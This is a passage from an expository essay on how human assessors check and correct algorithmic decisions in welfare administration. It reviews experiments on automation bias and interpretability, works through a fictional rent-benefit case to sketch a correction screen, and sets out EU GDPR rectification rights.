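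*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment with a similar tool in Colorado. Teams heard the full allegation read aloud before they saw the score. Workers could look up nearly all the information the algorithm used, and their training included examples of why they should not decide by the score alone. Teams with the tool were less likely than teams without it to investigate families with high scores, yet Grimon and Mills found possible benefits, including fewer repeat allegations. A team that disagrees with the score is therefore not necessarily making a worse decision.

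Allegheny County still uses its tool. In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it. In January 2023, the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* reported that federal lawyers were examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. In July 2026, *The Number That Knocks*, from an advocacy newsletter by the PMC Intelligence Desk, said the inquiry had still produced no public findings. It also reported that the federal government was offering up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 for child welfare agencies to try predictive tools, including on their hotlines.

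## Experiments on whether people notice unusual cases

Researchers cannot ethically give child welfare staff false scores, but they can safely test how people respond to wrong apartment prices. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model that badly overpriced a few unusual ones. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before they collected data. They expected people who could see how the model worked to be better at catching its mistakes, but in three of the four experiments those people were worse at it.

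### The model and its mistake

The participants were members of the American public on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for money. Everyone saw eight details of each apartment, including its size, the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the distance to the subway. The simpler version of the model used only two of them:

*price* = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

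This crude formula accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the apartments' prices. It misprices small apartments with several bathrooms because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The table shows the formula's prices for four one-bedroom apartments from the experiments.

| Square feet | Bathrooms | Model's price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 788 | 1 | $878,000 | $1,170,000 |
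| 750 | 2 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 726 | 3 | $1,516,000 | None (invented) |
| 350 | 3 | $1,140,000 | None (invented) |

If the 726-square-foot apartment had one bathroom, the formula would price it at $816,000.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups, one of which had no model. The other four had a model that used either two details about an apartment or all eight, and saw either the full formula or only the price it produced. The two-detail and eight-detail models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for every apartment except the one with two bathrooms. Any other difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

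Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real price each time, and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The apartments with two and three bathrooms came last, so that the model's mistakes on them could not discourage people from using it for the others.

### What seeing the formula did

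The model helped people on the ten ordinary apartments. The published version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports an average error of $331,000 for people without a model and between $232,000 and $248,000 for those with one. The model's average error on those apartments works out to about $178,000, so people would have done better by copying it. Seeing the formula did not make them follow the model more closely.

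For the two-bathroom apartment, people who had help from the model made larger errors than people who had none, and those who could see the model's formula made the largest errors.

The three-bathroom apartment gives the fairest comparison, because every version of the model priced it at $1.5 million. People who saw the formula stayed about $37,000 closer to that price, on average, than people who did not. A second experiment used 750 new participants and cut prices to a tenth to match those in the rest of the country. It found a gap of about $7,000 on a price of $150,000.

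The next table gives the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, calculated from the paper's test statistics. A gap of 0.35 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who could not see the formula would have moved further from the model's price about 60 per cent of the time. The fourth experiment measured distance slightly differently, so its two rows are best compared with each other.

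| Experiment | People with a model | What was different | Gap on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices cut to a tenth | 0.34 |
| 3 | 802 | Own estimate before seeing the model | 0.01 |
| 4 | 397 | No message | 0.37 |
| 4 | 403 | Message about the unusual layout | 0.00 |

These effects are modest, and hiding the formula did not make participants good at the task. In the first experiment, the group averages for the three-bathroom apartment ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. Two extra bathrooms may add some value, but even the lowest average was more than $400,000 above the formula's price for the same apartment with one bathroom.

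### Pointing out the bathrooms

In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red message whenever an apartment had three bathrooms. The message said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. People who saw it moved further from the model's price, by about a third of a standard deviation. For them, being able to see the formula no longer made a difference on the 726-square-foot apartment.

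For the 350-square-foot apartment, the gap fell from 0.35 to about 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant, but with about 200 people in each group, a drop of that size could be chance. The message clearly helped people correct the model, but whether it removed the whole disadvantage of seeing the formula is less certain.

### Estimating before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they learned there would be a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate beside the model's price and gave a final answer. People who could see the formula corrected the model as well as those who could not, and better than people who could see it in the first two experiments.

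Estimating first probably made people look at each apartment properly, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the message. The researchers did not randomly choose who estimated first within one experiment, and they also cut the number of practice apartments from ten to three and stopped asking participants to guess the model's price.

In a pilot study for this experiment, people estimated the price of one apartment, saw the model's price and moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-part formula soon began giving first estimates close to the model's price before they had seen it, probably because they had learned to add $350,000 for each bathroom. An assessor who handles similar files all day could do the same, and the first estimate would then no longer be an independent check.

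Wrong advice can also sway people who have already decided. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified and student participants interpreted medical images, saw an AI system's verdict and a heat map, and then decided again. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Answering first did not fully protect them, though the study does not show how they would have done if they had seen the AI's verdict from the start.

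### Whether people had too much to read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload made people who had a formula to read less likely to notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. The researchers also considered anchoring. In the first two experiments, people who knew the formula could guess the model's high price accurately, and may then have stayed near their own guess. People who did not know it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and stayed near that guess. The gap remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step, so this kind of anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

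The effect of the message fits the overload account, but there is another possible explanation. Someone who reads that each bathroom adds $350,000 may notice all three bathrooms and accept that they are worth that much. The message would then have worked by telling people who had already seen the layout that it mattered. Goldstein and colleagues did not record how people reasoned, so the experiments cannot show which explanation is right.

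I think information overload is a plausible explanation, but it has been only partly tested. If it were the main problem, people should have done clearly worse on the unusual apartments with the eight-part formula than with the two-part one. In the first experiment, the number of details made no significant difference on those apartments, and the researchers thought the effect too weak to pursue in the fourth. But on ordinary apartments, people who saw the long formula misjudged the model's price by $261,000 on average, compared with $132,000 for people who saw the short one.

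*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some support from a different kind of task, checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. When the screen listed all the agent's steps with summaries in between, people missed small errors that had large effects on the result.

These results do not justify hiding input data from assessors. Every participant in the apartment experiments could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the groups differed only in whether they also saw the formula. The experiments therefore do not show whether the hotline staff in Allegheny County would have done better with a list of the values behind each score.

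### What participants could not do

An assessor who saw three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment could check whether someone had typed 3 instead of 1. If so, correcting the entry would lower the price from $1,516,000 to $816,000. The participants had no floor plan to check, nobody to ask and no way to edit the entry. They could only override the model by giving a different price.

In the experiments, the inputs were always correct and only their combination was unusual. Someone good at spotting an odd layout may be no better than others at spotting a false zero in a family's history. The participants were not professionals, and they received between $1 and $2.50 regardless of how well they did. An experienced estate agent would probably have questioned the third bathroom sooner, though professionals are often misled too.

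### Professionals who see a wrong answer

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about hypothetical clients. A randomly chosen group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied how many were wrong, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent across caseworkers.

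Overall, the suggestions raised the average score from 49 to 70 per cent. The next table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Random guessing would have scored 20 to 25 per cent, so caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did no better than chance. The results for easy questions are the most worrying because most caseworkers could have answered those correctly alone, although there were only four such questions. Caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its accuracy and their opinion of it was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship.

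Four of the 45 questions involved slightly exceptional cases, where the right answer depended on the client's particular circumstances. For example, only elderly or disabled clients can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Caseworkers did worse on these questions whether or not they had a chatbot. They may have overlooked the client's age, or noticed it and not known the rule.

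The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment shows how well people catch errors from memory. It also tested advice that was wrong even though the data were correct. In Allegheny County, staff could open a family's file, and they did better at rejecting scores that were too low.

Experience only partly protects people against an automated system's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The system was right about the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

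People also sometimes accept advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The study contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues on 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice. The dermatologists were judging images in their own specialty, so they had independent evidence and knew how to read it.

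AI advice can help even in rare cases. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

### Asking for missing facts

Looking harder at the screen does not help when nobody has collected the relevant fact. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for requesting such facts with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. For example, a worker may say she quit over safety concerns while her employer says she simply left, and the official must decide what to ask each of them. The tool used the claim to suggest topics and draft questions, which the official could edit, delete or add to.

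The researchers ran a randomised trial on real past claims, and the state's quality assurance staff judged the questions. The tool produced better questions than those in the historical files, and officials liked it. But officials who used it did no better and were no faster than those who wrote their own questions, though the tool may have made their work more consistent. The unaided officials presumably also did better than the historical files, perhaps because they had more time or knew that someone would check their work. An agency that had compared the tool only with its old files would have credited it with an improvement that people could make without it.

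The trial measured the quality of the questions. Because the claims were old, it could not show whether claimants would have answered them or whether the answers would have changed any decisions.

None of these experiments let people change an input and recalculate the outcome, so they provide no direct evidence on whether assessors who can correct data do so accurately, or whether some would alter it to get the result they want, as Allegheny County's managers feared. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on human oversight more broadly for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success, or on theory.

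### What the prompts cost

A message about the particular case has the best evidence, since the researchers randomly chose who saw it. But they knew which apartments were unusual and showed the message only for those, so nobody received a false alarm. A working system would have to detect unusual cases by itself. Suppose it checks 10,000 files, of which 100 are exceptional, and flags 80 of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Assessors would see 575 warnings, 495 of them false. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take about 96 hours. That may be worthwhile if a wrong decision stops a family's income, but assessors may stop reading the warnings if they find that about six in seven are false.

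A general warning that the software can make mistakes is easier to produce but probably less useful. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence that such warnings work, and that they may also make people distrust good advice. When caseworkers answered easy questions, a correct suggestion raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 45, so a chatbot has to be right more than 81 per cent of the time to help. On hard questions, the gain was 45 points and the loss 9, so being right 17 per cent of the time would be enough. A warning that made caseworkers equally wary of every suggestion would protect them mainly on easy questions, where they had less need of the chatbot, and could lose them much of its benefit on hard ones.

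Making an estimate before seeing the algorithm's takes extra time on every case, including the ordinary ones. None of the apartment experiments reports how much. Caseworkers without a chatbot took a median of about 38 seconds per question, and those with one took 37, so asking for an unaided answer first could nearly double the time. If a welfare file takes an hour to read, estimating first would use up most of the time the algorithm was supposed to save.

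Hiding the formula takes no time and removed a small disadvantage in these experiments, but it also hides the evidence of what is wrong with the model. The researchers themselves chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see the formula's $350,000 figure for bathrooms and knew that it would make the model's predictions for those apartments wrong.

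## Designing a screen for checking, correcting and adding data

Participants in the apartment experiments could not check or correct the number of bathrooms. The Dutch data protection authority suggested letting assessors check and correct data, but it did not design a screen for this.

The application below is an illustration. The applicant, the council, its rules and all the amounts are fictional.

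### An application with two problems

A woman with a part-time job asks her local council for help with the rent. The council pays €300 a month, minus a fifth of any monthly income above €1,000. It also has a rule for detecting fraud, which gives 60 points to any application without an address. Applications with 50 points or more go to investigators.

Her February payslip shows €1,240.50, but a clerk misplaced the decimal point and entered €12,405.00. Her address is blank because she is hiding from a former partner and the population register withholds it. The software therefore recommends refusing the application and investigating her.

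The assessor's screen opens with the data and hides this recommendation until she has gone through it, so that the word "investigate" does not influence how she interprets the data.

| Item | Value used | Source and date | Mark on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €12,405.00 | Payslip of 28 February, entered by council staff on 3 March | Conflict: the employer's wage return gives €1,240.50 |
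| Address | Blank | Population register, 2 March | Missing: the register withholds it |
| Monthly rent | €640.00 | Tenancy agreement of 1 February | None |

She selects the income, and an image of the payslip opens beside it. The screen shows both amounts and does not choose between them, because an automatic choice would hide the conflict. The wage return supports the lower amount, but both documents come from the employer's payroll, so a payroll error could appear in both. If she doubted the payslip itself, she would need independent evidence, such as a bank statement. Here she can see that the clerk mistyped the amount, so she does not need to ask the applicant for anything.

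Records in two registers can agree and still be wrong. According to Digital Government's *2024 Quality Report on System of Base Registries* (2025), 99.9 per cent of people in the Dutch national population register have a correct link to the separate register of addresses and buildings, but 97.4 per cent of addresses in the population register correspond to reality. If someone moves out without telling anyone, their old address remains in both registers.

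The blank address needs different treatment. The screen should show whether a field is blank because nobody asked, the answer has not arrived, the question does not apply or disclosure would be dangerous. It must also keep the address from appearing elsewhere. For instance, the tenancy agreement contains the address, so an authorised colleague has blacked it out on the copy the assessor sees.

To decide the application, she only needs to know whether the woman lives in the council's area. She sends this question to the register office, and the screen shows whom she asked, what she asked and when an answer is due. Until the answer arrives, the application counts as waiting, not as suspicious. On 10 March the office answers yes, without giving the address.

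She then corrects the income. The screen asks for a reason and proof, so she selects "decimal point misplaced on entry" and links the payslip. The old amount stays in the file's history. The software calculates the benefit again:

€300 − 0.2 × (€1,240.50 − €1,000) = €251.90

| | Original data | Corrected income |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €12,405.00 | €1,240.50 |
| Monthly benefit | €0 | €251.90 |
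| Fraud points | 60 | 60 |
| Outcome | Refuse and investigate | Hold payment and investigate |

With the two outcomes side by side, she can see that correcting the income has made the woman eligible but has not led to a payment.

### When the algorithm has no field for a fact

The assessor adds a note that the register withholds the address for safety and has confirmed that the applicant lives in the area. She runs the calculation again and still gets 60 points, because the fraud rule checks only whether the address is blank or filled in. The screen should show that the note was not used in the calculation. Otherwise the assessor might think that the software had taken the danger to the applicant into account and still rated her as suspicious.

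She could remove the points by entering the council's own address, but that would put a false address in the file. Letters might then go astray, and if several assessors did the same, the records would show a dozen benefit claimants living at the council's office.

It is better to override the referral to investigators so that payments can start, and to report the gap to whoever maintains the rule. They can add a code for protected addresses that adds no points, then recalculate every open application with a blank address. Until they do, each person in her position will need an override.

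*Invoeringstoets Landelijke Aanpak Adreskwaliteit* (Schram and van Beek, 2024) reports a similar gap in the software for a Dutch national scheme that checks doubtful addresses. Staff at 12 municipalities said the software had few places to record other things they learned during an investigation, such as signs of debt problems. Some municipalities kept this information in their own systems, and some of it went unrecorded, so colleagues who could have helped did not hear about it.

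Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on government AI systems, argues that people must be able to present legally relevant factors that the automated process left out. A notes box meets that need only if the reviewer has the power to act on what it contains.

### Second approval and the log

A second person should approve the override, because it stops a fraud investigation. They should also approve any correction that reduces someone's benefit or lacks a supporting document. Correcting the decimal point probably doesn't need prior approval, since anyone can compare the new amount with the payslip later. If every small correction needed a supervisor's approval, assessors would have a reason to leave errors alone.

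The log records the old and new values, the reason, the proof, the people involved, the times and the version of the rules that produced each outcome. It should also record checks that found nothing wrong, so that a manager can tell whether an assessor opened the payslip and found it correct or never looked at it. The log records the address only as "protected", without the location.

### A working product

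Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers software that extracts data from documents and has several of these features. In AWS's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review*, a reviewer claims a document and sees its image on the left and the extracted values on the right. A box on the image marks where each value came from. The reviewer can change a value, which gets an "Edited" badge, and a revision history shows who changed what and when.

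The software calculates a confidence score for each value and requests a review if the score is below a threshold. AWS recommends 80 per cent as a starting point. These reviews help catch misreadings of blurred print and poor handwriting. But if the employer had printed the wrong amount, €12,405.00, on the payslip, the software could read it perfectly and nobody would review it. The editor shows values that meet the threshold in green, and a hurried reviewer could easily assume that green values are true.

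After saving a correction, the user has to press "Reprocess" to produce a new summary of the document and repeat the software's accuracy evaluation. A council using this product would have to connect it to its own benefit calculation. Otherwise the file could show €1,240.50 while the woman's refusal stood.

Administrators can skip all the remaining reviews of a document, and the software records who did so. AWS recommends spot checks on completed reviews but doesn't describe a second approval or report testing the screen with users.

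### Sending a correction to the source

In the woman's case, the payslip and the population register are both right, so the council has to correct only its own record and any copies it has passed on. Correcting an error is harder when the source record is wrong, because another organisation has to agree to change it.

Dutch government bodies must use the population register's official data, according to the government gazette, Staatscourant (2023), so one wrong address can affect many of them. *Adres in beeld* (2026), a leaflet from the association of Dutch municipalities (VNG), lists three main causes of wrong addresses: residents who do not report a move, residents who give a false address or none, and municipalities that enter data late or incorrectly.

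A public body that suspects an error must report it to the municipality responsible for the record. The municipality has five working days to take up the report. Its staff first look at administrative records. If these leave doubt, they can visit the home or ask neighbours. According to Staatscourant, they must keep a file, be able to give reasons for their decisions and burden the resident as little as possible.

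A report containing only "address doubtful" gives the municipality no evidence to start from. In a pilot described in Staatscourant (2015), public bodies agreed to try to support their doubts with data from their own work, so that municipalities could deal with the reports faster. A review screen could send such evidence with the correction, where the law allows it.

The source may take months to decide. In the address-checking scheme that Schram and van Beek studied, a municipality has four weeks to say whether it has changed the record, marked it as under investigation or taken no action. It has six months to finish any investigation. The "under investigation" mark can warn other users of the record before anyone knows the right answer. A benefit screen should likewise show that someone has disputed a value, and who is looking into it.

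### Finding earlier decisions that used the wrong value

Suppose the council had also used the €12,405 figure to set the woman's charge for home help, and had billed her €90 a month instead of €20. After two months, the council owes her €140. The assessor working on the rent application may not know about the home help, so the software has to keep a list of every calculation that used the figure.

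Once she corrects the income, the software can rerun those calculations with the rules that applied at the time. It should then send any changed outcomes to an assessor, because a rerun may reveal overpayments as well as underpayments. Deciding whether to reclaim an overpayment is separate from correcting the file.

The list also has to include other organisations that received the figure. The council should send each of them the correction and record whether they have accepted it. HMRC's Child Benefit process, as the auditors described it, had no step for telling the Home Office that a journey had never taken place.

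Correct data can also need a lasting note. Some municipalities told Schram and van Beek that the scheme kept flagging care homes and student houses they had already checked. They wanted to mark these addresses as known to stop the flags. That would save time, but the mark should expire or cover only the reason already checked, because a student who moved out two years ago can still be registered at an ordinary student house.

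### Choosing which files to check

An office with thousands of applications cannot examine every value this closely. The Dutch address scheme selects addresses in two ways, according to the rules in Staatscourant (2023). Public bodies can report their doubts, and software can search for addresses that reach the thresholds in a profile based on municipalities' experience. An office reviewing decisions has a wider choice of methods:

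- A *range rule* flags values outside set limits. A limit of €10,000 a month would catch the woman's false income, but would miss €320 typed as €3,200.
- A *conflict check* compares two sources, such as the typed income and the wage return. It misses any error that both contain.
- An *outlier score* measures how far a value, or a combination of values, is from what is usual. If applicants' incomes average €1,300 with a standard deviation of €400, an income of €12,405 is almost 28 standard deviations above the average. The score cannot tell a typing error from a redundancy payment.
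- *Model uncertainty* is a sign from the model itself that it may be wrong, such as a predicted chance close to 50 per cent or disagreement between several versions of the model. It gives little protection against false inputs, because a model can be very confident about a person who does not exist.
- A *random sample* selects files regardless of their contents, so it can reveal the kinds of error that the other methods miss.

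As with warnings about unusual cases, most flags will be false alarms if exceptional cases are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are exceptional, and a flag catches 90 per cent of them but also goes off for 5 per cent of ordinary cases. The share of flagged cases that are exceptional is:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 = 15.4%

The first row of the table applies this to 10,000 files. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

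| Assumption | Exceptional files flagged | Ordinary files flagged | Exceptional share of flags | Exceptional files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 1% false alarms instead of 5% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| 10% of cases exceptional instead of 1% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |

Catching the last ten exceptional files in the first row would raise the share only from 15 to 17 per cent. Cutting false alarms does far more to reduce an assessor's workload. The last row also shows that the same flag looks much better where exceptional cases are common, so an office should not rely on a success rate from elsewhere.

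If assessors treat a flag as an accusation, they will wrongly suspect 495 ordinary applicants and any of the 90 exceptional ones whose files are correct.

Random checks are a weak way to count rare misses. If the office draws 500 of the 9,415 unflagged files, it has about a 58 per cent chance of finding none of the ten exceptional ones. If it finds none, the true number could still plausibly be as high as 55. The sample is much better for finding common faults. If 3 per cent of the unflagged files contained a typing error, the sample would include about 15 of those files.

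Staff numbers also limit how many flagged files an office can check. Dutch municipalities can cap the number of address flags they receive, and some set the cap to zero in busy periods. If an office in the first row could check only 200 of its 585 flagged files, chosen at random, it would find about 31 exceptional cases and miss the other 59. Its records should show the remaining 385 files as unchecked, or the low number of corrections will look like evidence of good data.

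### What researchers have tested with users

Researchers call a system *contestable* if people can challenge and change what it does. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites a definition by the design researcher Kars Alfrink and colleagues, in which such systems are "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". Their framework combines five system features with six development practices. One feature is control over individual decisions, which can mean letting people add context when they cannot override the result directly.

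This is a sensible basis for a review screen, but the framework comes from a literature review. *Contestable Camera Cars* acknowledges that it had not been validated and that practitioners lacked examples they could readily apply. A year later, *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller et al., 2024) still noted that researchers had evaluated little of this work with practitioners.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found that most treated contesting a decision as an appeal or similar process afterwards, rather than something to design into the system. For the woman in the example, an appeal would begin only after the council had refused her. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) cites user research showing that contestability can affect how fair people think an AI system is. That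 is a reason to offer it, but people could think a system is fair because it has a correction button, even if nobody acts on the corrections.

The best experiment on editing used a different kind of task. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, gave 77 people half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The program started with ten labelled examples. In one group, 37 people could correct it only by labelling more messages. The other 40 could also see the words it relied on, and could add words, remove them or change how much each one counted. Their screen used arrows to show the effect of each change and had an unlimited undo button.

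The people who could edit words scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the program worked. Their programs also sorted messages more accurately, with an average score of 0.85 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.77 for the group that could only label messages. But labelling alone worked better with enough examples. When the researchers let the programs use every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's programs scored 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the editing group's. People in the label-only group had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the editing group.

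This result does not carry over directly to benefit decisions. Participants changed how the program treated all messages, whereas an assessor who corrects an income changes only one person's data. If assessors could also edit the fraud rule, a single assessor could remove the points for blank addresses for every applicant. Still, several of the program's design principles apply to both. Kulesza and colleagues wanted users to be able to act directly on an explanation, undo their changes and see even small effects of those changes. They also cite research on learning thermostats, whose owners stopped giving feedback when it appeared to have no effect. Kulesza and colleagues tested these features together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

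*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) examines facts that are available to people but not to a model. The researchers asked 664 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight details of each house, but the researchers withheld three of them from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and the quality of the materials. Without these, the model's accuracy fell from about 81 to 70 per cent.

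One group received no message about the missing details. A second group read a message about them once, at the start of training. A third group read that message and also saw a reminder beside every house. All three groups practised on 12 houses, learning the real price each time, and then priced 12 more without feedback.

| Group | How much closer people were to the real price than the model, on average |
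|---|---|
| No message | $17,466 |
| One message at the start | $15,560 |
| Message at the start and reminders | $20,226 |

People in every group improved on the model, but neither kind of message made them significantly more accurate, in statistical terms, than no message. Among less experienced participants, the single message made errors larger. The repeated reminders led experienced participants, who otherwise tended to use their own approach, to rely more on a combination of the model's price and the missing details.

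Holstein and colleagues suggest that people may have needed little help because they had only eight details to read and learned from the real prices during practice. An assessor may have a hundred values to read and never learn whether a decision was right, so reminders might help more in an office, though this experiment cannot show that. For the woman's application, the experiment gives some reason to mark the note about her address as "not used in the calculation" every time it appears, rather than mentioning the gap only once in a training course.

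| Feature of the screen | Evidence from users |
|---|---|
| Editing what a model uses, with undo and visible effects | Kulesza and colleagues found better understanding, and better results when examples were few |
| Marking facts the model cannot use | Holstein and colleagues found a change in how people worked, but no clear gain in accuracy |
| A message about an unusual case | In the apartment experiments, people moved further from a bad price |
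| Source image, editable values and history | AWS offers these but reports no user test |
| Second approval and reruns of earlier decisions | Not part of any of these experiments |

The table does not show whether assessors correct real people's data accurately, but an office could try the Dutch authority's idea of planted errors on closed files before introducing a new screen. Lawfare recommends testing such features on real-world examples before use and writing the requirements into supplier contracts. If the council's contract omitted a reason code for blank addresses, for instance, the supplier could charge extra to add one later.

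### The cost of checking

The main practical objection is that all this takes staff time. Dutch municipalities received €70 for each completed address investigation around 2016, according to *Landelijke Aanpak Adreskwaliteit vervolgt in 2016*, an announcement from NVVB, the association of civil registry staff. At that rate, investigating all 585 flagged files in the earlier calculation would cost €40,950. That is €455 for each exceptional case found, which is a lot to spend when the decision in that case may turn out to be right.

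Most checks should be cheaper than a visit to someone's home. The assessor corrected the woman's income by looking at one payslip. An automatic comparison with other records could also come before any investigation. If it keeps 90 per cent of the exceptional files in the queue and clears 80 per cent of the ordinary ones, 81 exceptional and 99 ordinary files remain. Investigating them would cost €12,600, or about €156 for each exceptional case, but the office would miss 19 exceptional cases instead of 10.

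### Uneven corrections and preferred outcomes

Assessors may check some people more than others. Imagine two districts with 1,000 applications each, 5 per cent of which contain an error. If assessors open 400 files in the first district and 100 in the second, they will find about 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. The log will make the first district look four times as unreliable, and a manager might send even more assessors there. To avoid this, the office should divide the number of errors found by the number of files opened, and use a random sample from both districts to decide where checking is most needed.

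It should also count how often corrections raise payments and how often they lower them. An assessor can enter only accurate values and still be unfair by looking for mistakes that cost the council money and ignoring those that cost applicants money.

Assessors may also change data to get the result they want, as managers in Allegheny County feared. Seeing the new outcome at once makes this easier. An assessor who believes the woman deserves more help could try several incomes until the benefit looked right, then search for a document to support one of them.

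Kulesza's participants learned from trying things out, so banning all experiments would deprive assessors of a way to learn. A reasonable compromise is to let them experiment freely on invented applications, but to require a reason and proof before the software recalculates a real one. The log should keep every calculation, including those the assessor later reverses. If a correction needs a second approval, the second person could see the proposed value and the proof before the resulting outcome. These measures should make it harder to work backwards from a preferred result, but they will not stop an assessor from accepting a forged payslip. The office therefore still needs to check some corrections with the employer.

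### Why not repair the source instead

Correcting a record at the source rather than locally can help every organisation that uses it, instead of only one. This is a strong argument for investing in good registers. Dutch income data is more than 99.98 per cent complete and correct, according to Digital Government. If the council had taken the woman's income directly from the wage return, no clerk could have misplaced the decimal point.

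But a decision can be wrong even when its source is right. No improvement to the population register would help the woman with the protected address, because the register correctly withholds her address and the fault is in the council's fraud rule. Some facts have no source to repair, because no organisation has ever recorded them.

Even when the source is wrong, the person may not be able to wait for a correction. If the error had been in the employer's wage return and had taken six months to resolve, as a Dutch address investigation can, the woman would have gone without €1,511.40 in rent support. The council could report the error to the source and, until it is resolved, mark the income as disputed and pay her based on the payslip.

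## Legal duties and rights to have data corrected

An assessor who bases the woman's payment on her payslip while someone checks the disputed income is following good practice, and European Union law requires parts of that practice. A council that holds an incorrect income figure for her must take reasonable steps to correct it, even if she never complains, and she has a right to demand the correction.

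The legal duty to correct data protects people who don't know what is in their files, but they usually depend on a regulator to enforce it. A person can use the right to correction herself, but only after she learns of the error, which is often after the decision.

### The duty of accuracy in European law

The legal duty to correct data and the right to have it corrected both come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to almost every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It covers simple database comparisons as well as machine-learning models.

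Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose it serves, and must be able to show that it complies. Because accuracy depends on purpose, a value derived from correct data can still be inaccurate. Australia is outside the GDPR, but a European agency that averaged annual incomes as Robodebt did could not defend false fortnightly figures by showing that the annual figure was right.

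What counts as a reasonable step is open to argument. An office with 10,000 files probably doesn't have to open every payslip, but it would find it harder to justify stopping someone's rent support without checking a wage return it already held.

### Correcting, completing and freezing a value

Article 16 gives people the right to *rectification*. *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reproduces the Court of Justice's description of this right. People can have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay". Taking into account the purpose of the processing, they can also have incomplete data completed, including by adding their own statement. The organisation normally has a month to respond, or up to three for a complex request.

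The woman in the rent example could use the first part of the right to correct her mistyped income and the second to add a statement that her address is blank because the register withholds it for her safety. But Article 16 does not expressly require the council to account for that statement in its fraud rule.

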